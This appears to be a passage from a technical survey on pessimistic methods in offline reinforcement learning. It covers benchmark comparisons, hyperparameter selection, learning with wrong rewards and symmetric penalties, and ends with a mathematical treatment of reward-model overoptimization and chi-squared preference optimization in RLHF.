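| Imitation | 39.8 | 103.7 |
| MOReL | 37.0 | 24.3 |

Of the methods compared, the ensemble methods SAC-N and EDAC are the closest to pessimistic value iteration, and they have the highest scores in the first column. On expert data they fall far behind plain imitation, which is already nearly optimal there. Tarasov and colleagues also report that neither can solve the AntMaze tasks. Penalising disagreement between critics seems to work well on varied data from the standard robots, while staying close to the behaviour policy seems to work on a wider range of data.

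CQL's place in this table is doubtful. Jackson and colleagues left it out of their unified algorithm because of its "substandard performance", but their version scores between 1 and 4 on the expert datasets, while the scores Tarasov and colleagues copied are between 97 and 110. This gap suggests a problem with the implementation or its settings rather than a flaw in the loss. Strong methods can also score lower in reruns. ReBRAC scored 102.0 on hopper-medium in its own paper and 101.8 in the code check, but *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduces a competing method, lists it at 60.6.

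Neither retest includes ATAC, the algorithm designed most directly from a theorem, so it has no ranking under equal conditions. CQL, MOPO and MOReL also have theorems, but their code departs from the theory, so a low score is not evidence against the theorems.

### Is value learning the bottleneck?

Value penalties address errors in the critic. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested whether such errors are the main limit on performance. In 15,488 runs across eight environments, they separately varied how much data the value function and the policy received. They used methods that train the value function before extracting a policy from it, so they could combine the same values with different extraction rules.

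A rule much like TD3+BC's actor, which follows the slope of $Q$ while staying close to recorded actions, matched or beat IQL's weighted imitation (AWR) in 15 of 16 settings. On a walking task with exploratory data, replacing AWR with this rule raised the score from 99 to 191 with IQL's values and from 94 to 193 with values for the behaviour policy alone, so the choice of values hardly mattered there. It mattered a great deal in a large AntMaze, where all three extraction rules scored 0 with the behaviour policy's values and between 12 and 24 with IQL's.

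Park and colleagues give several reasons for AWR's weakness. Its actions stay within the range of recorded ones, and a few transitions with very large weights can dominate training and cause overfitting. It can also raise the probability of every recorded action, good or bad, because all the weights are positive.

A second experiment continued training IQL online on six tasks and measured how far its actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, the error on recorded states stayed flat, while the error on states the policy itself visited fell as returns rose. So before the online training, the policy already did about as well as it could on recorded states but failed on unfamiliar ones. Noisier expert data, which cover more states, generally gave better policies than cleaner data, as one would expect from theorems that depend on coverage.

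The value functions in the study never evaluate unseen actions during training, which already removes the overestimation that CQL and the ensembles are meant to correct. The findings therefore show what limits performance once overestimation is under control, and don't show that value penalties are unnecessary. A penalty on unfamiliar actions gives the policy no information about how to act in an unfamiliar state, and may even make it harder to act well there. Moving IQL's actions a small step up the slope of $Q$ at test time improved many results, but a penalty that grows with distance from the data would tilt that slope back towards recorded actions.

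### Choosing the penalty without the test environment

In the theorems, the penalty depends on the sizes of the dataset and the function class, but the constants are too large for practical use. Published scores usually come from the settings that worked best in the test environment. ReBRAC's penalty weight for the actor ranges from 0.0005 to 1 across datasets.

Tarasov and colleagues measured how much this tuning is worth. They computed the expected score of the best policy when a user tries out a given number of randomly chosen settings in the real environment:

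| Tasks and method | 1 setting | 5 settings | 10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, IQL | 65.0 | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| Robots, ReBRAC | 62.0 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| AntMaze, IQL | 29.8 | 48.7 | 53.2 |
| AntMaze, ReBRAC | 67.9 | 78.3 | 79.9 |
| Simulated hand, IQL | 53.1 | 53.9 | 54.1 |
| Simulated hand, ReBRAC | 44.1 | 57.8 | 58.6 |

A user who cannot run any trials should expect IQL to do better than ReBRAC on the robots and the hand, although ReBRAC does better on both after five trials. Tuned settings may also not carry over to a new problem. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) notes that ReBRAC's tuned settings are optimal only with the rewards supplied in the datasets.

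The simplest offline alternative is to train several policies and pick the one with the highest average critic value. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) does this for a policy that sets how long buses wait at stops, then checks each candidate in 100 simulated episodes. When used to choose a penalty, this rule tends to pick the least pessimistic critic, which may also be the most wrong, because a smaller penalty generally produces higher values. In the two rooms, it would pick the failed policy, with an estimated value of 10, over the optimal one, with 5.26.

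Importance sampling avoids the critic but is unreliable over many steps. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) instead tests settings in a model learned from logged transitions, though for agents that will go on to learn online. ATAC's guarantee relative to the behaviour policy holds for any penalty weight, which limits the damage from a bad choice but doesn't identify a good one.

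No offline method for tuning hyperparameters has yet replaced online testing. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) still calls tuning IQL's $\tau$ without online tests a key challenge. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) tunes each method on one default task per environment, while *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) reports results both for a single shared setting and for settings tuned to each dataset.

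When a few online trials are possible, running them is probably the better option. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a small online budget between testing candidate policies and training them further, using forecasts of how much each will improve. This made better use of the budget than committing to one policy at the start or dividing the trials equally among all of them.

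## Success without a penalty and with wrong rewards

Several experiments fit poorly with the explanation given so far, that pessimism keeps a learner away from overrated actions while the recorded rewards show which of the remaining actions are best. NEUBAY, an algorithm without an uncertainty penalty, competes with methods that have one. ATAC and PSPI teach a simulated robot to hop even when every reward in the dataset is zero. A network trained on values far below the truth can act better in a new environment than one trained on nearly accurate values.

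### Averaging over plausible models

Worst-case methods choose the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible model. NEUBAY, the long-rollout method from *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, maximizes the average return instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid\mathcal{D})}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

Here $P(M\mid\mathcal{D})$ is the posterior probability of model $M$ given the data. The policy may depend on everything that has happened in the episode so far. This matters because the real environment is fixed but unknown, and early experience helps the agent work out which model it is in.

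A two-armed bandit shows how leaving out the penalty can help. The log contains 1,000 pulls of arm 0, whose mean reward is 0.5, and none of arm 1. After training, the agent gets 100 pulls. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, it always pulls arm 0 and averages 0.5, regardless of arm 1's mean reward. Without the penalty, it tries arm 1 briefly and keeps pulling it if its rewards are higher. In tests with means for arm 1 between 0.01 and 0.99, the agent without the penalty did slightly worse than the penalized agent when arm 1 was the worse arm, and clearly better when arm 1 was the better arm.

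Suppose the agent pulls arm 1 ten times and then settles on the better arm. If arm 1 has a mean of 0.01, the agent loses about 4.9 in total reward. If the mean is 0.99, it gains about 49. If all means from 0 to 1 are equally likely, arm 1 pays 0.5 on average, the same as arm 0, so an agent that had to choose one arm for good would gain nothing on average by choosing arm 1. Arm 1 is worth trying only because the agent can learn from early pulls.

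The lower confidence bound rule guarantees a small loss only against arms that the log covers, so none of this contradicts its guarantee. The Bayesian agent accepts a small loss against the covered arm for a chance of finding a better one. Its success depends on the prior, since the log contains no information about arm 1. In NEUBAY, the prior is the range of predictions that a set of randomly initialized networks happens to produce. In the bandit, the prior included means both above and below 0.5.

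The paper also proves that the Bayesian policy beats the worst-case policy by a definite margin in some problems. The margin depends on a version of the model-based coverage coefficient that averages squared model errors over the posterior before dividing. Suppose a model with 90% posterior probability has a mean squared error of 0.01 on both the data and the policy's path, while a model with 10% probability has an error of 0 on the data and 0.25 on the path. The second model makes the worst-case coefficient infinite, but the averaged one is only $0.034/0.009 \approx 3.8$. More data could shrink the 0.01 but not the 0.25, so the averaged coefficient would keep growing and the error would not necessarily disappear.

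### Why long rollouts reduce overestimation

Dropping the penalty brings back the overestimation that it was controlling. Short rollouts end in states whose values training never corrects, which is the edge-of-reach problem. NEUBAY counters this by simulating much further. Updating the values along a rollout of $H$ steps has the same effect as giving its first state the target

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j \hat r_j + \gamma^H Q(\hat s_H,\hat a_H),$$

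in which only the last term relies on a value estimate. If that estimate is off by $\epsilon$ and each update along the way adds an error of at most $\delta$, the error at the start is at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,\delta + \gamma^H\epsilon.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and a final estimate that is 1,000 too high, the second term shrinks as follows:

| Rollout length | 5 | 64 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
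| Error passed back to the start | 951 | 526 | 76 | 6 |

The bound measures error relative to the policy's value in the learned model, so it does not account for errors in the model itself. NEUBAY limits those errors by stopping each rollout when the model's uncertainty, measured by the disagreement among 100 networks, exceeds the largest value at any recorded state and action. Unlike MOReL's HALT state, this cut-off adds no penalty, because NEUBAY keeps the critic's estimate for the last state.

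Two further choices help keep long rollouts usable. Each rollout uses the same network throughout, because the posterior describes uncertainty about one fixed environment. Layer normalization limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without it, predictions on halfcheetah-medium-expert diverged after about ten steps.

### Results on 33 datasets

NEUBAY's average scores are close to the best competing results on the D4RL robot tasks but well below them in the mazes. The table compares it with the best model-based method on each benchmark. NeoRL is a second set of robot datasets, collected by less varied policies.

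| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best model-based competitor |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL robots (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Simulated hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (6) | 28.9 | 64.9 |

It had the highest mean score on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

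Lowering the uncertainty threshold shortened the rollouts and sharply reduced scores. With the threshold at the 90th percentile of disagreement on the data, rollouts lasted roughly 1 to 10 steps, as in most earlier work. The average score on the D4RL robots fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and final scores on 16 datasets across the benchmarks were 5 or less. The critics' values rose far above the policies' actual returns, much as in the experiments with short rollouts and true dynamics.

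Conservative methods kept their advantage mainly on narrow data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. On hopper-medium, which comes from a single policy, adding an uncertainty penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8. But on the four AntMaze tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero, even the smallest penalty lowered the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

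On the robots, long rollouts seem to matter much more to NEUBAY's success than adapting during an episode, which is how the bandit example suggests it succeeds. Adapting requires memory, and removing the policy's memory had little effect on the robots. Their average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. In the four mazes, however, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3.

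NEUBAY also has some caution built in. The labels for training its critics use the lower of two estimates drawn from ten critics. This technique comes from online RL, and the paper doesn't count it as explicit conservatism. The paper reports that replacing it with standard SAC makes only a secondary difference, but SAC commonly uses the lower of two critics as well. NEUBAY needs tuning in the simulator for each dataset, including the relative weight of real and simulated data. A high weight on real data reduces over-reliance on the model without an explicit penalty.

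### Training on zero, random and negated rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) kept the pessimistic algorithms but replaced every recorded reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the original reward. They then measured the true return of the learned policies. Their roughly 16,000 training runs covered ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from past states and a target return.

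In the Hopper and Walker2d datasets with wrong rewards, they also deleted the transitions in which the robot falls. To separate the effect of this deletion from the effect of the rewards, they ran the algorithms with the true rewards and the falls deleted. The table gives D4RL scores over ten seeds.

| Dataset and method | True | True, no falls | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
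| hopper-medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium, PSPI | 94.5 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
| hopper-medium, IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| hopper-medium, CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| hopper-medium-replay, PSPI | 101.4 | 99.1 | 32.4 | 46.9 | 31.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay, IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
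| hopper-medium-replay, CQL | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

On hopper-medium, where the behaviour policy scores 44.3, ATAC scored higher with each of the wrong rewards than with the true one. The decision transformer, which has no pessimism, scored between 62 and 64 with all four kinds of reward. On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC and PSPI needed the true reward for their best scores, but they still beat the behaviour policy's 15.0 without it.

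Once the falls are removed, IQL and CQL do about as badly on hopper-medium-replay with the true rewards as with the wrong ones. Li and colleagues suspect that bootstrapping becomes less stable without terminal states. The low scores with wrong rewards are therefore weak evidence that these two methods are unusually sensitive to the reward.

### How pessimism can replace the reward

Hopper's true reward includes a bonus for every step upright, and the episode ends when the robot falls. Suppose hopping earns 0.5 per step, so the negated reward is −0.5. With $\gamma=0.99$, hopping forever is then worth −50. An online learner's best policy would be to fall immediately, because ending the episode stops the losses. When the offline data contain no falls, however, falling leads to states outside the data. If a pessimistic critic assigns those states a reward of −1 per step, falling after 100 steps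 is worth about −68, so the learner keeps hopping even with the negated reward.

Li and colleagues call this incentive to stay within the data a survival instinct. It produces a good policy only if staying within the data tends to mean doing the task well. In hopper-medium, a trajectory's score is almost proportional to its length. When trained with zero rewards, ATAC's policy stayed upright for an average of 999.7 of 1,000 possible steps, compared with 808 when trained on the true rewards and 457 in the data.

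The theorem behind this explanation shows that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem. It maximizes return under the recorded reward $\tilde r$, subject to the policy never leaving the data's support:

$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_\pi\big[d^D(s_t,a_t)=0 \text{ for some } t\big]=0.$$

Li and colleagues say that the data have a positive bias if every near-solution of this problem also has a nearly optimal true return. The wrong reward then does little harm. A pessimistic learner can therefore succeed if either the reward is correct or the data have this bias, provided the data cover the optimal policy. The proof applies to algorithms such as ATAC, PSPI, MOPO and MOReL, but not to their deep implementations, because it doesn't account for the difficulty of finding the best policy.

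The result depends mostly on the condition on the data. Data collected by an optimal policy satisfy it for any reward, because the learner can stay within those data only by following that policy. HalfCheetah data from weaker policies generally do not, because every episode lasts 1,000 steps however badly the robot runs. With wrong rewards, the algorithms at best roughly matched imitation on most of these datasets. The medium-replay datasets for the other two robots contain many ways of staying upright, so the learner needs the reward to choose among them. More varied data raise the best return a learner can achieve with the right reward, but they can make a wrong reward more harmful.

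The data can also contain information about the goal even when the rewards don't. Li and colleagues tested 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot arms, and marked success by ending each successful trajectory with a terminal flag. The learner treats the flagged state as lasting forever, whereas failed trajectories run out of time. ATAC and PSPI generally reached the goal at least as often as imitation, whatever the rewards. Without the flags, every trajectory would last 500 steps, and Li and colleagues note that the data would not in general have the bias.

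### Protection from a bad reward, or concealment of one

The effect is useful when people have already kept bad behaviour out of the data. A robotics team that stops its machines before they crash may not need a reward that penalizes every kind of crash. To test this, Li and colleagues deleted all unsafe transitions from 16 navigation datasets and ran ATAC without any safety constraint. It stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialized method on each task. But on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, its cost was about three to six times the limit. Deleting unsafe transitions does not guarantee safety if the learned policy still goes outside the remaining data.

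In a benchmark, the same effect can hide a bad reward or an algorithm that makes little use of a good one. ATAC scored 94 on hopper-medium with no reward information, so that score does not show that a learner maximized returns. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. They estimate a dataset's bias by dividing the optimal return by the difference between the optimal return and the worst return from the three wrong rewards. If D4RL scores are used in place of returns, with 100 as the optimum, ATAC's results give a bias of about 12 for hopper-medium and 2 for hopper-medium-replay.

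This control requires the true reward for evaluation. Li and colleagues also used the true return to choose how pessimistic each algorithm should be, separately for each dataset and kind of reward. Someone with only a wrong reward could not tune the algorithm this way and might get a much worse policy.

Correcting the reward may also fail to change the behaviour. Suppose a hospital's records never show a certain treatment for one group of patients. Even if a new reward gave that group's recovery more weight, a pessimistic learner would still avoid the treatment for them. Li and colleagues warn that offline RL can preserve social biases in this way, and that relabelling the data with a different reward does not easily remove them.

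### Penalties that respect a symmetry

Uneven data also affect how well a pessimistic value function carries over to new environments. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue that the pattern of the penalty can matter more than its size. They test this on a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The shoulder can be anywhere on a circle, and the hand has to reach the centre. The agent trains with four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and is then tested on all the others without further training.

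Rotating the whole scene does not change which joint movements are best, so the true Q-values are the same at every rotation. A symmetric penalty preserves this property. For example, subtracting 1,000 from every value makes all the estimates very inaccurate but changes no decision. A much smaller penalty that varies with the shoulder's position may cause the network to learn a difference that is not part of the task.

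Weltevrede and colleagues prove two theorems about networks that learn to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values:

- **Symmetric penalties can be arbitrarily large.** If the values respect the symmetry in the training environments and the best action leads by a wide enough margin, the policy is optimal in the new environments with high probability. The required margin does not depend on how far the values lie below the truth.
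- **A milder penalty can generalize worse.** In some problems, two sets of values both give optimal behaviour in training, but the far more pessimistic, symmetric set leads to optimal behaviour in the new environments and the milder, asymmetric set does not.

Both theorems assume infinitely wide networks and training environments related by an exact symmetry. They also assume values that already produce optimal behaviour in training, so they don't cover learning those values from a dataset. The second theorem is only an existence result for specially constructed problems.

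The arm does not exactly satisfy the second theorem's conditions, but experiments with ordinary networks gave similar results. The table shows returns averaged over 50 seeds. The size of the penalty is the largest amount by which any value falls below its true value. The best return is about 1.

| Largest penalty | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
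| Symmetric, new positions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Asymmetric, new positions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The comparison at a penalty of 1 best isolates generalization, because both networks perform perfectly in training but earn 0.99 and 0.68 at new positions. At a penalty of 10, the asymmetric network fails in training, so its result of 0.23 does not measure generalization alone. The symmetric network also did better with a penalty of 0.1 or 1 than with 0.01. That would fit the first theorem if the larger penalties also widened the best action's lead.

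The dataset largely determines how the penalty varies. With 10,000 samples at one shoulder position and 100 at another, a lower confidence bound subtracts ten times as much at the second, even though the task is the same at both. An accurate measure of uncertainty can therefore break the symmetry. A learner that used the symmetry could pool the samples and apply the same small penalty at both positions.

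Weltevrede and colleagues tried to restore the symmetry in IQL's policy network, using data from one shoulder position and copies rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. One method trained on the copies as extra data. Another added a consistency loss, which penalizes the network for giving different outputs for a state and its rotated copy. The table gives returns at new positions, averaged over 20 seeds.

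| Data | No copies | Copies as extra data | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The results for CQL were similar. This experiment supports enforcing the symmetry, but it did not vary the amount of pessimism, so it does not test the theorems' claim about penalty size. Enforcing a symmetry also requires knowing the right one in advance. That is easy for an arm on a circle, but a hospital would have to know which differences between patients do not affect the best treatment.

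## Pessimism about learned reward models: the guarantees

The datasets discussed so far record a reward for every action. Developers who train a language model on human preferences have no such record, so they estimate the reward from people's choices between pairs of responses. This estimate is reliable only for responses similar to the ones people compared, and a policy that maximizes it can therefore fail in the same way as one that maximizes an uncorrected Q-function. Several of the same remedies apply.

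### Preference training as a one-step problem

The prompt $x$ is the state, the complete response $y$ is the action, and the episode ends after one step, so preference training is a contextual bandit. In the standard setup, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (the language model before preference training) writes two responses to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the choice depends on the difference between two unknown rewards:

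$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. Maximum likelihood then picks the reward function $\hat r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a policy to maximize

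$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

As in any bandit, there is no bootstrapping. But there are astronomically many possible responses, and maximizing the learned reward favors those whose reward the model overestimates. This causes overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

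Coverage carries over directly, with the reference policy as the behaviour policy. The theory here mostly uses the average ratio instead of the largest one:

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Suppose 5% of the reference model's answers to a maths question are correct. A policy that gives only those answers, in the same proportions, has a coefficient of 20. The coefficient is far larger for a policy that always gives one particular answer. If the reference model assigns a probability of 0.82 to each word of a 100-word answer, the answer's probability is about $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion, and the coefficient is about 485 million.

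### When the most likely reward misleads

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses rewards that are linear in known features, $r^*(x,y)=\theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y)$. For a language model, $\phi$ could be the input to its last layer. The paper shows that the maximum-likelihood reward can be accurate wherever there are comparisons and still lead to a bad policy.

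Their counterexample has four responses to one prompt. The true weights on the two relevant features are −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | $n-1$ against B |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 | $n-1$ against A, one against C |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | one against B |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

The many comparisons of A with B determine the second weight accurately. The first weight depends on the single comparison of B with C, which B wins 27% of the time although C is better. When B wins, the estimated first weight is positive, so A or B appears to be the best response. Choosing either one loses at least 1 in reward compared with D. More comparisons of A with B do not help, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every $n > 1$.

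Their remedy, pessimistic maximum likelihood, keeps every weight vector in a confidence region around the estimate $\hat\theta$ and judges each policy by the worst of them. The lower bound has a formula:

$$J^-(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top u_\pi - w\,\big\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}u_\pi\big\rVert, \qquad u_\pi = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x,\pi(x))\big]-v.$$

Here $w$ is the radius of the region, $\Sigma$ is the average outer product of the feature differences in the comparisons, $\lambda$ is a small regularizer and $v$ is a fixed feature vector. Subtracting $v$ is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If C is the baseline in the example and there are 10,000 comparisons, the penalty on B is about 100 times the penalty on D, because only one comparison determines B's reward relative to C. D appears in no comparison, but its penalty is small because its reward relative to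 C equals the difference in reward between A and B.

The penalty applies to a policy's average feature vector, so this is pessimism over whole reward functions and not a separate penalty for each response. The three-line argument gives, when $\Sigma$ is invertible and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}})-J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\big\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}u_{\pi_{\text{cp}}}\big\rVert,$$

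where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of $\sigma$ over the allowed range of reward differences. The last factor measures coverage of the comparator only. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on the dependence on $n$, $d$ and coverage. The factor $1/\kappa$ reflects a weakness of comparisons as data. If one response is much better than another, people nearly always choose it, and their choices reveal little about the size of the gap. The slope is 0.25 at a reward difference of 0 and about 0.007 at a difference of 5.

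For a neural reward model, the confidence region has no such formula, and the paper's error bound for nonlinear rewards includes a term that more data does not remove. Zhu and colleagues suggest using deep offline RL algorithms such as CQL and ATAC as approximations, or keeping the policy close to the original model. They regard their analysis as a rationale for the penalties that developers already use to keep the policy close, but it does not establish whether the usual KL penalty is strong enough.

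### Why the KL penalty is weak

Suppose a policy copies the reference model 90% of the time and otherwise gives one response whose reference probability is $e^{-20}$. The two divergences from the reference policy are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{KL} &\approx 0.1\log\big(0.1\,e^{20}\big)+0.9\log 0.9 \approx 1.7 \text{ nats},\\
\chi^2 = C_\pi-1 &\approx 0.1^2\,e^{20}+0.9^2-1 \approx 4.9 \text{ million}.
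\end{aligned}$$

With $\beta=0.05$, a common setting, giving the response 10% of the time incurs a KL penalty of about 0.08. If the reward model overrates the response by 1, this change raises the learned reward by 0.1, so the RLHF objective increases. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. If every other response has a learned reward of 0, the overrated one gains a factor of $e^{20}$ over the rest, and the policy gives it half the time.

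The chi-squared divergence is large in this example because it tracks how far a reward error can grow when the policy changes. Let $\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(\hat r-r^*)^2]$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's own responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[|\hat r-r^*|\big] \le \sqrt{C_\pi\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

An error of 1 on a response with probability $e^{-20}$ adds only two billionths to $\varepsilon^2$, so no ordinary test set would reveal it. For the policy that gives this response 10% of the time, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{4.9\times10^6\times2.1\times10^{-9}}\approx0.1$, which matches the policy's actual error. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, so a small KL divergence does not rule out a large error.

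The inequality also yields a lower bound on every policy's value. Write $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ for its value under the learned reward. Because $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}-\beta C$ is at most $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$ for every $C$,

$$J(\pi) \ge J_{\hat r}(\pi)-\sqrt{C_\pi\varepsilon^2} \ge J_{\hat r}(\pi)-\beta C_\pi-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximizing the learned reward minus $\beta C_\pi$ maximizes a valid lower bound. The developer doesn't have to estimate the uncertainty of individual responses. By the three-line argument, the loss against a comparator is at most $\sqrt{C_{\pi_{\text{cp}}}\varepsilon^2}+\beta C_{\pi_{\text{cp}}}+\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$. Choosing the best $\beta$ reduces this bound to $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi_{\text{cp}}}}$. In the tabular case, CQL's penalty is the same divergence, measured from the behaviour policy.

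### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, turned this argument into a practical method by changing one line of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

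Substituting the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry likelihood cancels the constant and leaves a loss that involves only the policy. Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) replaces the logarithm with the link function $\varphi(z)=z+\log z$:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{(x,y_+,y_-)} \log\sigma\left(\text{clip}\left[\beta\varphi\Big(\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}\Big)-\beta\varphi\Big(\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\Big)\right]\right),$$

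where $y_+$ is the preferred response and clipping keeps the implied reward difference within a plausible range. The new link corresponds to a penalty of $\beta(\tfrac12\chi^2+\text{KL})$. The chi-squared part supplies the pessimism. The KL part remains because a pure chi-squared penalty can set probabilities to exactly 0, where the substitution fails. In the example with $\beta=0.05$, the overrated response becomes about 18 times as likely instead of moving from two in a billion to one in two.

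Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}})-J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi_{\text{cp}}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for a suitable $\beta$, where rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $V$ bounds the reward differences that policies in the class $\Pi$ can imply. The class must contain the best policy under the mixed penalty. The exponential factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model and is about 22,000 for $R=5$, so the bound describes how the loss scales and says little about its size. The best $\beta$ also depends on the comparator's unknown coverage. A choice that ignores coverage gives a bound proportional to $C_{\pi_{\text{cp}}}$ instead of its square root.

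### A lower bound for KL methods

No choice of $\beta$ gives DPO a comparable guarantee. The proof by Huang and colleagues uses a prompt with four responses. The reference policy gives response 0 half the time, responses 1 and 2 with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and response 3 otherwise. Two candidate reward functions both assign 0.5 to response 0 and 0 to response 3. One assigns 1 to response 1 and 0 to response 2, and the other swaps those two values.

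With $n$ comparisons, responses 1 and 2 are both absent from the data about 13% of the time. The candidate reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. No method could find the best response from such data. But the policy that always gives response 0 has a coverage coefficient of only 2, so a pessimistic learner should do nearly as well as that policy. The table gives the learner's exact loss relative to that policy for $n=1{,}000$ when it has picked the wrong reward function.

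| $\beta$ | KL penalty | Mixed chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

A large enough $\beta$ makes the KL penalty work on this prompt, but no $\beta$ works once a second prompt is added. If response 0 is better than the others on the second prompt by only about $1/(2\log n)$, a KL-regularized policy with $\beta$ at or above that value loses more than a quarter of the advantage, and one with a smaller $\beta$ fails on the first prompt. The loss is therefore at least of order $1/\log n$ with constant probability, whatever the $\beta$. Halving a loss of this order requires squaring the number of comparisons, whereas χPO needs only four times as many to halve its loss.

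The first prompt also shows a known behavior of DPO, which often lowers the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses. At $\beta=0.03$, the probability of response 0 falls from 50% to less than 0.01%, and response 3 also becomes less likely. Nearly all the probability goes to a response that nobody has evaluated.

### Tests of χPO

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged whether each summary beat a baseline. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three seeds.

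| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

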